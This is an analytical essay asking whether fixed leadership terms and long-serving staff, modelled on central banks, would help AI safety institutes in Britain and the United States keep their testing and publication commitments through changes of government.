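# Leadership tenure and staff continuity at AI safety institutes, compared with central banks

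## The institutes, the central banks and what durability means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States set up the first two between November 2023 and February 2024. Since then Britain has had three prime ministers and the United States has changed president, and both governments have renamed their institute and revised its instructions.

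Central banks, which issue a country's money and set its interest rates, have dealt with changes of government for much longer than AI safety institutes have. Most rich countries now appoint the head of the central bank, the governor, for a term that is fixed by law and that the government cannot end at will. The governor leads a staff of economists and bank supervisors, many of whom spend their working lives at the bank. Institute directors have no protected term, and most of their staff arrived recently. Would an institute keep its commitments better through a change of government if its director had a protected term and its staff stayed as long as many central bank staff do?

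### What an institute does

The institutes mainly test models before release. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic gives an institute's researchers early access to a model, and they try to find out how much harm it could do. They might check whether it can help a novice make progress towards a biological weapon, or break into a computer network unaided. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the American institute. This is useful because a tester learns little from a model's refusals about what it could do once somebody gets round them. The institute cannot block a release. It reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether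 to release the model.

The institutes also do a good deal of research alongside their testing. The British institute, which calls itself the AI Security Institute and reports "over 100 technical staff" on its website, works on safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage from a model that does not). The American institute also drafts voluntary guidelines for industry.

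### Two institutes, five names

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had created earlier that year. No act of Parliament established it. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answered to a minister.

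Labour won the election of July 2024, and the following February its science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change was announced on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. His accompanying statement to MPs and peers, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), presented the new name as a better label for the priorities staff had "always focussed on", though a minister has good reason to present a change as continuity. Both documents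 still include the older concern that models themselves, and not only the people misusing them, could become dangerous.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the science department, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* put the institute under the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government. Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specified its new location as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside a new AI Taskforce set up to promote growth and the use of AI in public services. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, which could give it more influence or leave it more exposed to the prime minister's short-term priorities.

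The American institute goes back to an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. On 7 February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as director and Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist, as chief technology officer. Kelly said she wanted to build the institute into "a long-term asset for the country and the world". The executive order was a weak basis for that, because any president could revoke it. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, though the institute stayed open.

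On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He presented the change as a break with the past, whereas Kyle had played down his own renaming. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate dangerous capabilities, but only for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new tasks include comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift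 away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records, and the American institute got its third name. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". The change seems to mean very little for the institute's work, since the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The June 2025 renaming did come with new instructions, so an outsider could not have told from the names alone which renaming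 changed the institute's tasks.

### The commitments at stake

A commitment here is something an institute has undertaken to keep doing. The best known are the testing agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements.

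These memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out at the time in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They also need two willing parties. If Anthropic stopped handing over models, the institute could not keep its side of the agreement, even with a firm director and experienced staff.

The agreements have outlived the administration that made them, but their terms have changed. When CAISI announced similar deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI deals as "ongoing", under updated memoranda. The British institute also depends on companies' goodwill. It advertises priority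 access to leading models and has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

Publication is another commitment, and an easier one to neglect because outsiders seldom know what they are missing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers had not released. An institute has good reason to withhold some of what it learns about an unreleased product or about how to build a weapon. But the number of completed tests does not show how much the public or Congress gets to read. Some publication continues. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a joint exercise with the British institute, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.

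Research programmes on control or alignment take years to produce useful results, and a minister can end one without announcing it by asking its staff to work on something more urgent.

### What central banks do, and why governments keep them at a distance

A central bank governor leads the decisions on interest rates, usually with a committee, and answers for them in public. The staff forecast the economy, trade in financial markets for the bank and, in many countries, supervise commercial banks. Governments keep this work at a distance because they have reason not to trust themselves with it. Suppose a government promises 2 per cent inflation, and workers accept 2 per cent pay rises because of that promise. Before an election, the government can cut interest rates and let prices rise by 5 per cent. Real wages fall by about 3 per cent, firms hire, and unemployment drops in time for the vote.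 The next year, workers ask for 5 per cent, and the country has the higher inflation without the extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise that is sensible to make becomes tempting to break once people have relied on it. The promise is easier to believe if the decision belongs to a governor who faces no election and whom ministers cannot dismiss for keeping rates high.

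A government can be similarly tempted to break promises about its institute. It may sincerely promise to publish test results, then prefer silence when a result embarrasses a national champion or complicates a trade negotiation. But breaking a promise about inflation works because wage bargainers have already acted on it, while a government that quietly stops publishing gains whether or not anyone relied on the reports.

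### Three tests of durability

"Did the institute survive?" is too blunt a question. Durability here means survival across a change of government, and it divides into three tests.

- **Does the organisation survive?** It passes if a recognisable successor carries on with the staff and the work, under whatever name and in whatever ministry.
- **Does its technical capacity survive?** It passes if the institute could still run the hardest test it was able to run before the change, which takes skilled people, computing power and access to models.
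- **Do its commitments survive?** To judge this one has to write down what the institute had undertaken before the change, and then check each item afterwards.

An institute can survive and keep its capacity while dropping its commitments, as an invented case illustrates. A small country has a Model Testing Office with 60 staff. The office has committed to testing whether each major model could help someone make biological weapons before the model is released, and to publishing a summary within a month. An election brings in a government that likes the office. The new minister keeps the director, dismisses nobody, raises the staff to 70 and buys more computers. She also asks the office to send summaries only to her and to test foreign models first. A year later the office runs 20 tests, up from 12, and runs them better. But it has published nothing, and several domestic models have gone on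 sale untested.

A fixed term would have helped in this case only if the director had been both willing and legally entitled to refuse the minister.

Some real cases will be harder to score than this one. A renegotiated testing agreement keeps part of the old promise, and whether the lost part was important depends on the terms. The tests also show only what survived, not whether it should have. A new government may have good grounds for dropping a commitment, and voters may have elected it to do so.

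### Four views

People who want durable institutes disagree about what would make them so. Four positions are worth separating:

- Fixed terms for leaders would let a director resist pressure to abandon a commitment without losing the job.
- A permanent professional staff would carry skills, records and habits of work from one government to the next, whoever was in charge.
- Short contracts and recruits from AI companies serve an institute better than long careers do, because the technology moves so fast that up-to-date skill is worth more than continuity.
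- Law and money matter more than personnel, since a body with duties in statute and a secure income can survive losing its people, and a body without them can lose its purpose while everyone stays.

These views can be partly true together. A fixed term, for instance, stops a government from pushing a leader out but doesn't stop the leader from leaving. Axios reported that officials pushed Collin Burns out after four days as head of CAISI. No statute would have kept Jade Leung in her full-time post as the British institute's chief technology officer, which she gave up in September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

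### Where the comparison is weak

Central banks have legal powers. The US Federal Reserve can move borrowing costs across the economy by changing the interest rate it pays to commercial banks, without anyone else's agreement. A bank supervisor can demand documents and punish a refusal, whereas an AI safety institute has to ask for cooperation. Protecting a governor's term therefore protects decisions that take effect, but the same protection for an institute director might preserve little more than the right to make requests.

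Central banks also have their own income. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from its earnings, largely interest on the bonds it holds, and does not need Congress to vote it a budget. The institutes depend on public money that ministers and legislators can cut, so a government that cannot dismiss a director could still remove the funding for all her staff.

Outsiders can also check a central bank's results more easily than an AI safety institute's. Britain's inflation target is 2 per cent, and official statisticians publish the actual rate every month, so a governor who gives way to ministers will sooner or later have to explain why inflation missed the target. AI safety has no comparable figure. An institute could stop looking for a particular danger and, unless the danger struck, its published record might look much the same as before.

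There is also far more evidence on central banks. Economists can compare dozens of them over many decades, through coups, inflations and ordinary elections. The two institutes have about three years of history each, and neither has had a director with a fixed term, so nobody can yet observe what effect a fixed term would have. The central bank record can show whether tenure protects an institution that already has power and money, but applying that finding to a body that has neither requires a further argument.

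## The case for fixed terms for leaders

The argument for protecting a leader's term comes from monetary economics, and it holds even if every minister is honest. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government choosing the best policy at each moment can end up worse off than one that commits to a rule in advance. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build anyway, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist. The committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2004) treated this as a general problem that affects taxes as well as monetary policy.

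### Why a government would tie its own hands

Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the argument into a small model of inflation in the early 1980s. Take the government from the previous section, which promises 2 per cent inflation and is then tempted by 5. Suppose that its loss in any year is:

loss = ½ × (inflation − 2)² − 3 × (inflation − expected inflation)

The first part is the harm from missing the target, which grows faster as the miss gets bigger. The second part is the gain in jobs from inflation that workers did not expect. The 3 is an invented figure for how much the government values each point of unexpected inflation.

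Workers form an expectation of inflation and sign their wage deals before the government chooses inflation. An extra point of inflation now brings a gain of 3, and the harm it does grows the further inflation is above 2 per cent. The government raises inflation until the harm from a little more equals the gain, which happens at 5 per cent. It makes this choice whatever workers expected. Workers can work this out, so they expect 5 per cent.

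| Workers expect | Government delivers | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | −4.5 (a gain) |
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 2% | 9 |

The government wants the outcome in the second row but ends up with the one in the third. It would prefer the first row to the third, but it can't get there simply by choosing 2 per cent inflation, because workers who don't believe it will still ask for 5 per cent wage rises. If it then delivers 2 per cent inflation, real wages will be too high and cause unemployment, as in the fourth row.

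Kenneth Rogoff's solution was to give the decision to a "conservative central banker" who dislikes inflation more than the government does (summarised for the International Monetary Fund in Lybek 2004, *Central Bank Autonomy, Accountability, and Governance*). If she minds missing the inflation target three times as much as the government does, she keeps inflation to 3 per cent. Workers expect that rate, and the loss by the government's own measure falls from 4.5 to 0.5. An even stricter banker would bring inflation closer to 2 per cent, but Rogoff thought she would do too little for employment after a shock such as a jump in oil prices.

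Once workers have signed for 3 per cent, the government could replace the central banker with somebody who shares its own preferences, run inflation at 5, and turn its loss of 0.5 into a gain of 1.5, so sacking her is worth 2 to the government. If it would lose more than 2 from a court fight and a fall in the bond market, she stays, and workers were right to expect 3. If it would lose less than that, workers expect 5 from the start and the appointment achieves nothing. A protected term therefore works if the government would lose more than it gained by removing her, even if removal remains possible.

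*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story about the same difficulty. Frog puts the cookies in a box so that he and Toad will stop eating them, but Toad points out that they can open the box. Frog then ties the box with string and puts it on a high shelf, but Toad points out that they can reach it with a ladder.

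Some evidence supports this mechanism. If lenders believe that a government has handed control of inflation to its central bank, they should stop charging extra for inflation risk. Lybek cites an event study by Spiegel in which interest rates fell when Britain announced the Bank of England's new legal framework in 1997. Overall, he calls the empirical studies supportive "but not compelling". He also cites a study by Daunfeldt and Luna, which found that inflation had often fallen before the law changed. Some governments may have protected their central bank because they had already decided to fight inflation.

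### The matching temptation in AI testing

A government with an AI safety institute faces a similar temptation to suppress or soften an unwelcome test result that it has promised to publish, such as one that embarrasses a leading domestic company during trade talks. Publishing the result would hurt ministers immediately, while delaying it or softening the summary would do them almost no harm that anyone could trace to the decision.

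The harm comes later, and it affects favorable reports too. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem and readers suspect the government of softening bad reports. Every report now looks clean, so each has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and a developer whose model is safe gets much less credit for it. The government has fooled nobody, but its reports have lost their value, which is the counterpart of the third row in the table.

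It is harder for an institute to withhold a report entirely if people know which models it has tested, because they will take a missing report as a bad sign. Publishing a list of completed tests would therefore reduce the temptation to withhold reports, even if nobody's job were protected.

An institute's promises to developers fit the economists' argument more closely than its promise to publish does, because the developer has to act first, as the workers did. A company hands over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, on the understanding that the institute will use it to look for dangers. Another part of government may then want to use what the testers learn for something else, such as gaining leverage over the company in an unrelated dispute. A company that foresees this will share less, and it can do so immediately because the agreements are voluntary.

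A fixed term would help only if the director resembled Rogoff's banker, meaning that she cared more than the minister does about accurate reports and keeping promises. A scientist whose reputation depends on the reports might care more. A fixed term would make no difference if the director agreed with the minister about what to hide.

### How to make a leader hard to remove

The simplest approach is to give leaders long terms. Lybek recommends that a central bank governor's term be longer than the election cycle of the body with the most say in choosing the governor. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that independence declines seriously once governors change more often than every four or five years. They reasoned that a governor whose tenure is shorter than the government's is easier to influence and has little reason to start anything that will outlast the next election. The president of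 the European Central Bank and the governor of the Bank of England each serve eight years. A US president's term lasts four years and a British Parliament at most five, so a six-year term for an institute director would be longer than either.

Even with a long term, a governor who wants another has a reason in the last year or two to please whoever decides on her reappointment. A non-renewable term removes that reason. Neither the European Central Bank's president nor the Bank of England's governor can serve a second term, which is unusual. According to Central Banking's *Governors serve unlimited terms in half of central banks*, a report on a 2025 survey, half of 64 central banks put no limit on consecutive terms and only three allowed just one. Terms averaged five years, and most governors could lose the job before their term ended.

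Staggered terms protect a board rather than a single person. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and one term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year, as the Federal Reserve explains. A president in office from 20 January 2025 to 20 January 2029 therefore sees scheduled vacancies in only two of the seven seats, in January 2026 and January 2028. A majority takes four seats, so a president who relied on scheduled vacancies alone would have to win re-election and would reach a majority at the start of the eighth year in office.

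Early departures upset this arithmetic because each resignation gives the president an extra appointment. The law limits the effect by having a replacement serve only the rest of the departed governor's term. By June 2026, President Trump needed to replace only one more governor, Lisa Cook, to gain a majority (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The chair's position is also less secure than a governor's 14-year term suggests, because the president picks a chair from among the governors, with the Senate's consent, for only four years at a time. When Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026, Kevin Warsh replaced him, though Powell stayed on the board as a governor.

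Fixed terms alone do not prevent leaders from leaving early, but the Federal Reserve Act includes a rule to discourage it. Governors may not work for a bank in the Fed's system for two years after they leave, unless they have completed a full term. The equivalent for an AI safety institute would be a two-year bar on jobs at the companies it tests, waived for directors who complete their terms. Such a bar might also deter some of the best candidates.

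These devices do little if the government can dismiss the leader at will, so they usually come with rules that allow removal only for cause. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove the president of the European Central Bank, for serious misconduct or unfitness, and only if the bank's own governing bodies ask it to. The Bank of England can remove its governor, with the chancellor's consent, on grounds such as bankruptcy, long absence or unfitness. The US president may remove a Fed governor "for cause", which the Act does not define. Trump tried to remove Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay while she fights the case. According to Sherman, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that for-cause protection would become "little more than at-will employment" if a president could act without giving notice first or facing court review afterwards.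 Such rules may still not restrain a government that is determined to get its way.

On the same day, the Supreme Court made it much harder to protect anyone outside the Fed from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the majority held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal at will. The ruling probably applies to dozens of similar bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), but it left open whether Congress may protect officials appointed by an agency head, and the director of the US institute appears to be one.

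The majority relied on the commission's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue companies, all of which it counted as executive power that the president must control. The Supreme Court added that not every office Congress creates has such power. The US institute currently has none of those powers, so Congress may, oddly, find it easier to protect a director who can only ask for cooperation than one who could block a dangerous release. Even that is uncertain, because the institute is part of the Commerce Department, and the majority also said that the president must be able to dismiss anyone under his "general administrative control".

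### Scoring the protection

Cukierman and colleagues' 1992 index scores central bank laws from 0 to 1. Economists have since proposed newer indexes, such as the one in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024), but the 1992 index has four questions about the chief executive that are easy to apply to other bodies.

| Question | Scores |
|---|---|
| How long is the term? | Under 4 years, or at the appointer's discretion: 0. Four years: 0.25. Five: 0.50. Six to eight: 0.75. Over eight: 1 |
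| Who appoints? | One or two members of the executive: 0. The executive collectively: 0.25. The legislature: 0.50. A council of the bank's board, executive and legislature: 0.75. The bank's board: 1 |
| Who can dismiss, and why? | The executive, unconditionally: 0. At the executive's discretion: 0.17. The legislature, unconditionally: 0.33. At the legislature's discretion: 0.50. At the bank board's discretion: 0.67. Only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.83. No provision for dismissal: 1 |
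| May the leader hold other government offices? | No rule against it: 0. Only with the executive's permission: 0.50. No: 1 |

The leader's score is the simple average of the four answers, and it counts for only 20 per cent of the index. Limits on lending to the government count for 50 per cent, and the bank's objectives and its say over policy count for 15 per cent each.

For the 1980s, Cukierman and colleagues scored the Bank of England 0.50 for the governor's five-year term, 0 for appointment, 0.83 for dismissal and 1 for other offices, an average of 0.58. The governor's term is now eight years, which raises the term score to 0.75 and the average to 0.65. With a 20 per cent weight, that average contributes 0.13 to the full index, out of a possible 0.20.

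The head of the US institute has no fixed term, which scores 0. The commerce secretary announced the first director's appointment in 2024, and appointment by one member of the executive also scores 0. Dismissal scores 0, or 0.17 at most, given that officials pushed Collin Burns out after four days. The post has no statute, so it has no specific rule about holding other offices, which also scores 0. The average is 0, or 0.04 with the higher score for dismissal.

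In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, the June 2026 advertisement for the post, specified a minimum assignment of three years and asked candidates to confirm that they agreed to it. But it described the three years as "an expectation only", outside the contract and binding on neither the employer nor the director. Even a binding three-year term would score 0 on this scale, because it is under four years.

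Appointment is harder to score. The director is a civil servant, and the department must recruit on merit through open competition, which prevents a minister from appointing an unqualified friend. The index has no category for that, and since senior officials of one department make the choice, the nearest answer scores 0. For dismissal, 0.17 is a fair score, because the department can move the director to another post without dismissing her, and the question is whether she keeps this one. There is a case for 0.83, which would raise the average to 0.21, because civil servants normally lose their jobs for misconduct, poor performance or redundancy and not for their views, but that seems too generous. The advertisement contains no rule on holding other government offices, so the last answer scores 0.

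| | Bank of England governor, current term | Head of US institute | Director of British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Appointment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Other offices | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0 | 0.04 |

The second decimal place of these scores means little. Cukierman and colleagues gave the US central bank 0 for dismissal, perhaps because the law protects a governor's seat without separately protecting the chair's job. Changing that one answer to 0.83 would raise the chair's average from 0.44 to 0.65, level with the Bank of England. The gap between the governors and the institute heads remains under any reasonable scoring.

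That gap would be easy to close on paper. A law giving the US director a six-year term, protection from dismissal without cause and a ban on holding other offices would raise the score from 0 to 0.65 without giving the institute any new power or money. Britain's case is further complicated because two people run the institute. The AI Security Institute described its director and chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the director responsible for policy, national security and operations and the chief research officer for the science. Ministers who wanted different findings might gain more by replacing the chief research officer than the director.

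### The wrong leader for years

A fixed term protects bad appointments as well as good ones, and this matters more in a new field. If Elizabeth Kelly had received an eight-year term when she became the US institute's first director in February 2024, it would have run until February 2032. Nobody could have known in 2024 which skills the job would need after early 2028. Central banking also changes, but a governor's main task in 2032 will probably be similar to what it was in 2024. A poor Fed governor also has only one of the board's seven votes, whereas a poor institute director runs the whole institute, or half of it in Britain.

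Supporters of fixed terms can reply that a leader protected from ministers can still be accountable to someone else. Lybek accepts poor performance as a ground for dismissing a governor, provided that the law defines it against specific targets and an independent judicial procedure decides the case. An institute's targets would have to be about procedure, since no monthly statistic measures AI risk. They might require the institute to test every major model it has access to before release, or to publish each summary within a month. However, a director could meet such targets with shallow tests, and a hostile government could make her miss them by cutting her staff.

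A board would probably answer the objection better. Its members would serve staggered terms, and they could dismiss the director at any time, while the minister could not. In the 1992 index, dismissal at the board's discretion scores 0.67, not far below the 0.83 for a governor whom nobody can remove over policy. But the board would need members who understand how advanced models are tested and have no stake in the companies that build them, and there may not be many such people.

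It would also help to protect only part of the director's job from political control. Lybek distinguishes central banks that choose their own goals from those that have only "instrument autonomy", where elected politicians set the target and the bank decides how to reach it. He thinks the second arrangement removes the worry about unelected officials making political choices. At an institute, a new minister would decide which dangers to study, and the director would decide what each report said and when it came out. A director who had fallen behind the field would then do less harm, because the minister could still redirect the work. But a minister who wanted to avoid bad news could choose questions that were unlikely to produce any.

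## The case for a permanent professional staff

A director can sign an agreement to test models before release, but the staff write the questions, get the model running, decide how intensively to test it and argue with the developer about the results. The commitment depends on them at least as much as on the director. A fixed term protects one person, or two in Britain, while a permanent staff would give a new minister dozens of people who already know what the institute has promised and how to do it.

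### How central banks keep their people

Many central banks control their own pay and hiring. The Federal Reserve Board sets its own terms of employment, mostly outside the rules that cover other federal employees, according to a 2019 review by its inspector general, *The Board Can Take Additional Steps to Advance Workforce Planning*. An institute inside a ministry normally has to follow the government's pay rules.

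The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes how the bank recruits, trains and keeps its staff. The bank takes university students for eight-week internships and moves new graduates between departments. In 2024/25 it helped 30 employees study for further qualifications, including two for PhDs. It compares salaries with market surveys and gives some pay rises specifically to keep people. It also plans who will succeed its senior managers, and its governor, Michele Bullock, was previously the deputy governor.

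Research departments at central banks give economists a reason to stay by offering something like an academic career. The Federal Reserve System employed 945 economists in 2022, according to Axios' *Black economists make up only 1.5% of Fed staff* (2022).

Staff turnover at central banks seems to be low. At the Reserve Bank of Australia, 7.0 per cent of staff left voluntarily in 2024/25. Australian employers in general reported turnover of 13.5 per cent in an April 2026 survey, the lowest since the survey began in 2023 (HCAMag's *Australian workers stay put as economic uncertainty bites*, 2026), though the two figures may not count the same departures. The Bank of Ghana lost 64 of its roughly 2,300 staff in 2024, or just under 3 per cent, based on figures in GhanaWeb's *BoG staff strength rose by 6%, with 2,368 workers* (2025). Across 25 central banks, an average of 14 per cent of risk management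 staff left over three years, or about 5 per cent a year, although one bank lost 80 per cent (Central Banking's *Exit rate of risk management staff averages over 10%*).

These differences add up between elections. If 7 per cent of staff leave each year, about three-quarters of the people in post at one election will still be there four years later. At 13.5 per cent a year, a little over half will. The British institute's 24-month contracts could expire twice in that time.

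Low turnover does not guarantee an experienced staff, however. The Reserve Bank of Australia grew by 265 people in 2024/25, to 2,039, so at least one employee in eight had been there for less than a year. About 30 per cent of its staff, including every senior leader, were on contracts with a maximum term. Long service also leads to many retirements at around the same time. In 2017, 44 per cent of the Federal Reserve Board's senior officers were due to become eligible to retire within five years. Central banks also cut jobs. In March 2026 the Bank of England said 446 of its more than 5,700 staff would leave under a voluntary scheme, for which over 700 had applied (Bloomberg's *Bank of England Cuts 8% of Headcount in Push to Slash Costs* (2026)).

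### What staff carry from one government to the next

Much of what a good tester knows is never written down. Suppose a team tests whether a model can break into a computer network, and the model fails. The model may lack the skill, or the team may have given it a clumsy prompt, the wrong software or too few attempts. Experienced testers are more likely to know which. A new team could follow the same written procedure and get a lower score. It could then report that the model was safer than it was, while the minister could still truthfully say that the institute had kept its promise to test.

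Bank supervisors worry about losing institutional knowledge when staff leave. In 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and examines banks, cut its staff from about 6,300 to 5,000. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC's inspector general warned this loss of knowledge could make it harder to respond to a crisis, though the warning did not measure any harm.

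Bank examiners also get to know the firms. An examiner who has inspected the same bank for years knows which manager gives straight answers and which spreadsheet to ask for. Such relationships probably matter more at an AI safety institute, because it cannot compel anyone to answer. A developer's engineers might tell a tester they trust, but not a stranger, that a safeguard is unreliable. The same closeness could make a tester go easy on a company, especially one he hopes to work for. FEDweek reported that about a quarter of departing employees in FDIC exit surveys were leaving for banks or other private employers.

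Staff also draft the options that leaders choose from. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board give its members technical advice and help them prepare testimony to Congress. A new institute director would similarly inherit a draft test plan. If the plan includes tests for biological weapons risk, dropping them will take a deliberate decision, and somebody will probably ask her to explain it. If the staff who used to write the plan have left, the new plan could omit those tests simply because nobody thought of them.

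But the leader still controls who else hears the staff's advice. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia was holding down the interest rate on certain government bonds, and by mid-year some senior staff had told the governor that it should stop. The bank's board did not learn of their views, according to an independent review of the bank quoted by Firstlinks. The bank gave up the policy that October, under pressure from financial markets.

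Professional reputation gives staff a personal reason to object when a leader wants to distort a result. Central bank economists often publish under their own names, and future employers may read their work, so an economist who skews a forecast to please a minister risks her standing in the profession. Similarly, a tester at an AI safety institute who has published her methods can object if a minister weakens her findings. If that fails, she can resign, and other researchers will understand why. This protection is much weaker for secret work, because outsiders can't blame a tester for a misleading summary if they don't know who ran the test or what it found.

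Good records can expose a reversal even when nobody objects. An institute could keep a register of each model it receives, with the date, the version, the tests it ran and when it published the results. A list of completed tests would leave out the tests that never happened. In the invented Model Testing Office, the register would show which models the office had skipped while its total number of tests went up. Outsiders would learn this only if the office published the register or had to show it to legislators.

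Official statistics are easier to protect because people expect them on a fixed date and would notice if a monthly jobs figure failed to appear. A quiet change in how the staff calculated it would be harder to spot, and outsiders might depend on those staff to point it out. President Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, and employees feared that political interference would follow, according to Government Executive's *Political Appointees*.

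### Why experts would bother to learn

All of this assumes that someone acquires the knowledge in the first place. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, modeled when officials do this. In the model, a legislature decides how much freedom to give an official, and the official decides whether to become an expert and whether to stay. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about material rewards. Expertise lets an official see how a policy will turn out, but at least part of it is useful only in that job. An official who expects to lose the job, or to have no influence in it, therefore has little reason to acquire expertise.

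Suppose, to use invented numbers, that learning an institute's methods takes enough effort that a tester will do it only if the benefit to her is at least 10. Using that knowledge to influence decisions is worth 6 to her in her first two years and 8 in the next two, when she has more freedom. Staying for the second two years also means giving up 2 in pay she could have earned elsewhere. If she is certain to keep her job, her benefit is 6 + 8 − 2 = 12, so she makes the effort. If she has only an even chance of keeping it after the first two years, her expected benefit is 6 + ½ × 6 = 9, so she doesn't. She needs at least a two-in-three chance of keeping her job to make the effort worthwhile.

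Job security encourages testers to build expertise only if they also have influence over policy. If the minister ignores their recommendations, a tester who cares about policy has no reason to learn, however safe her job is. Testers who don't care about policy don't learn either, and they leave for better pay. The only experts who stay are people with strong views about policy. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all".

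The legislature must also find the bargain worthwhile. It gains from expert decisions but loses when the experts steer policy towards their own preferences. If their views are too far from its own, it does better to give them no freedom, and then nobody invests in expertise. This weakens the case for relying on a permanent staff to protect commitments when governments change. The model implies that the arrangement is most likely to break down when the new government disagrees most with the staff, which is when the commitments most need protection.

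The theory also fits some of a tester's skills better than others. Gailmard and Patty note that people will learn portable skills anyway, because other employers pay for them. Someone who is good at getting the best performance out of a language model can take that skill to an AI company. Knowing how the institute's classified tests work, or how far to trust a particular developer's account of its safeguards, is worth much less elsewhere. A permanent post would therefore do more to encourage staff to acquire this less portable knowledge. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found, in a model of public agencies, that the pay and promotion rules needed to keep experts depend greatly on whether their skills have value in the private sector.

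Daniel Carpenter's 2001 history of US federal agencies, on which Gailmard and Patty build, is more hopeful. Carpenter argued that an agency can develop abilities of its own and, through its reputation, gain more autonomy than politicians choose to give it. Once businesses, farmers or newspapers rely on an agency's work, a politician who overrules it has to answer to them as well as to the staff. An AI safety institute would find it hard to gain autonomy this way if it reported mainly to developers and ministers, because few other people would notice if its work got worse.

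### What happens when staff change with the government

Some of the best evidence on replacing staff comes from Brazilian local government. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with those where the ruling party narrowly held it. Because these elections were close, the two groups should be similar in other ways, so later differences between them probably result from the change of party.

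New parties brought in new people at every level, not just managers. In an earlier working paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the same economists found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party, and that the hiring was concentrated in the first few months. Test scores in municipally controlled schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move the median pupil nationally to the 47th or 48th percentile. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the result with only minor computational differences.

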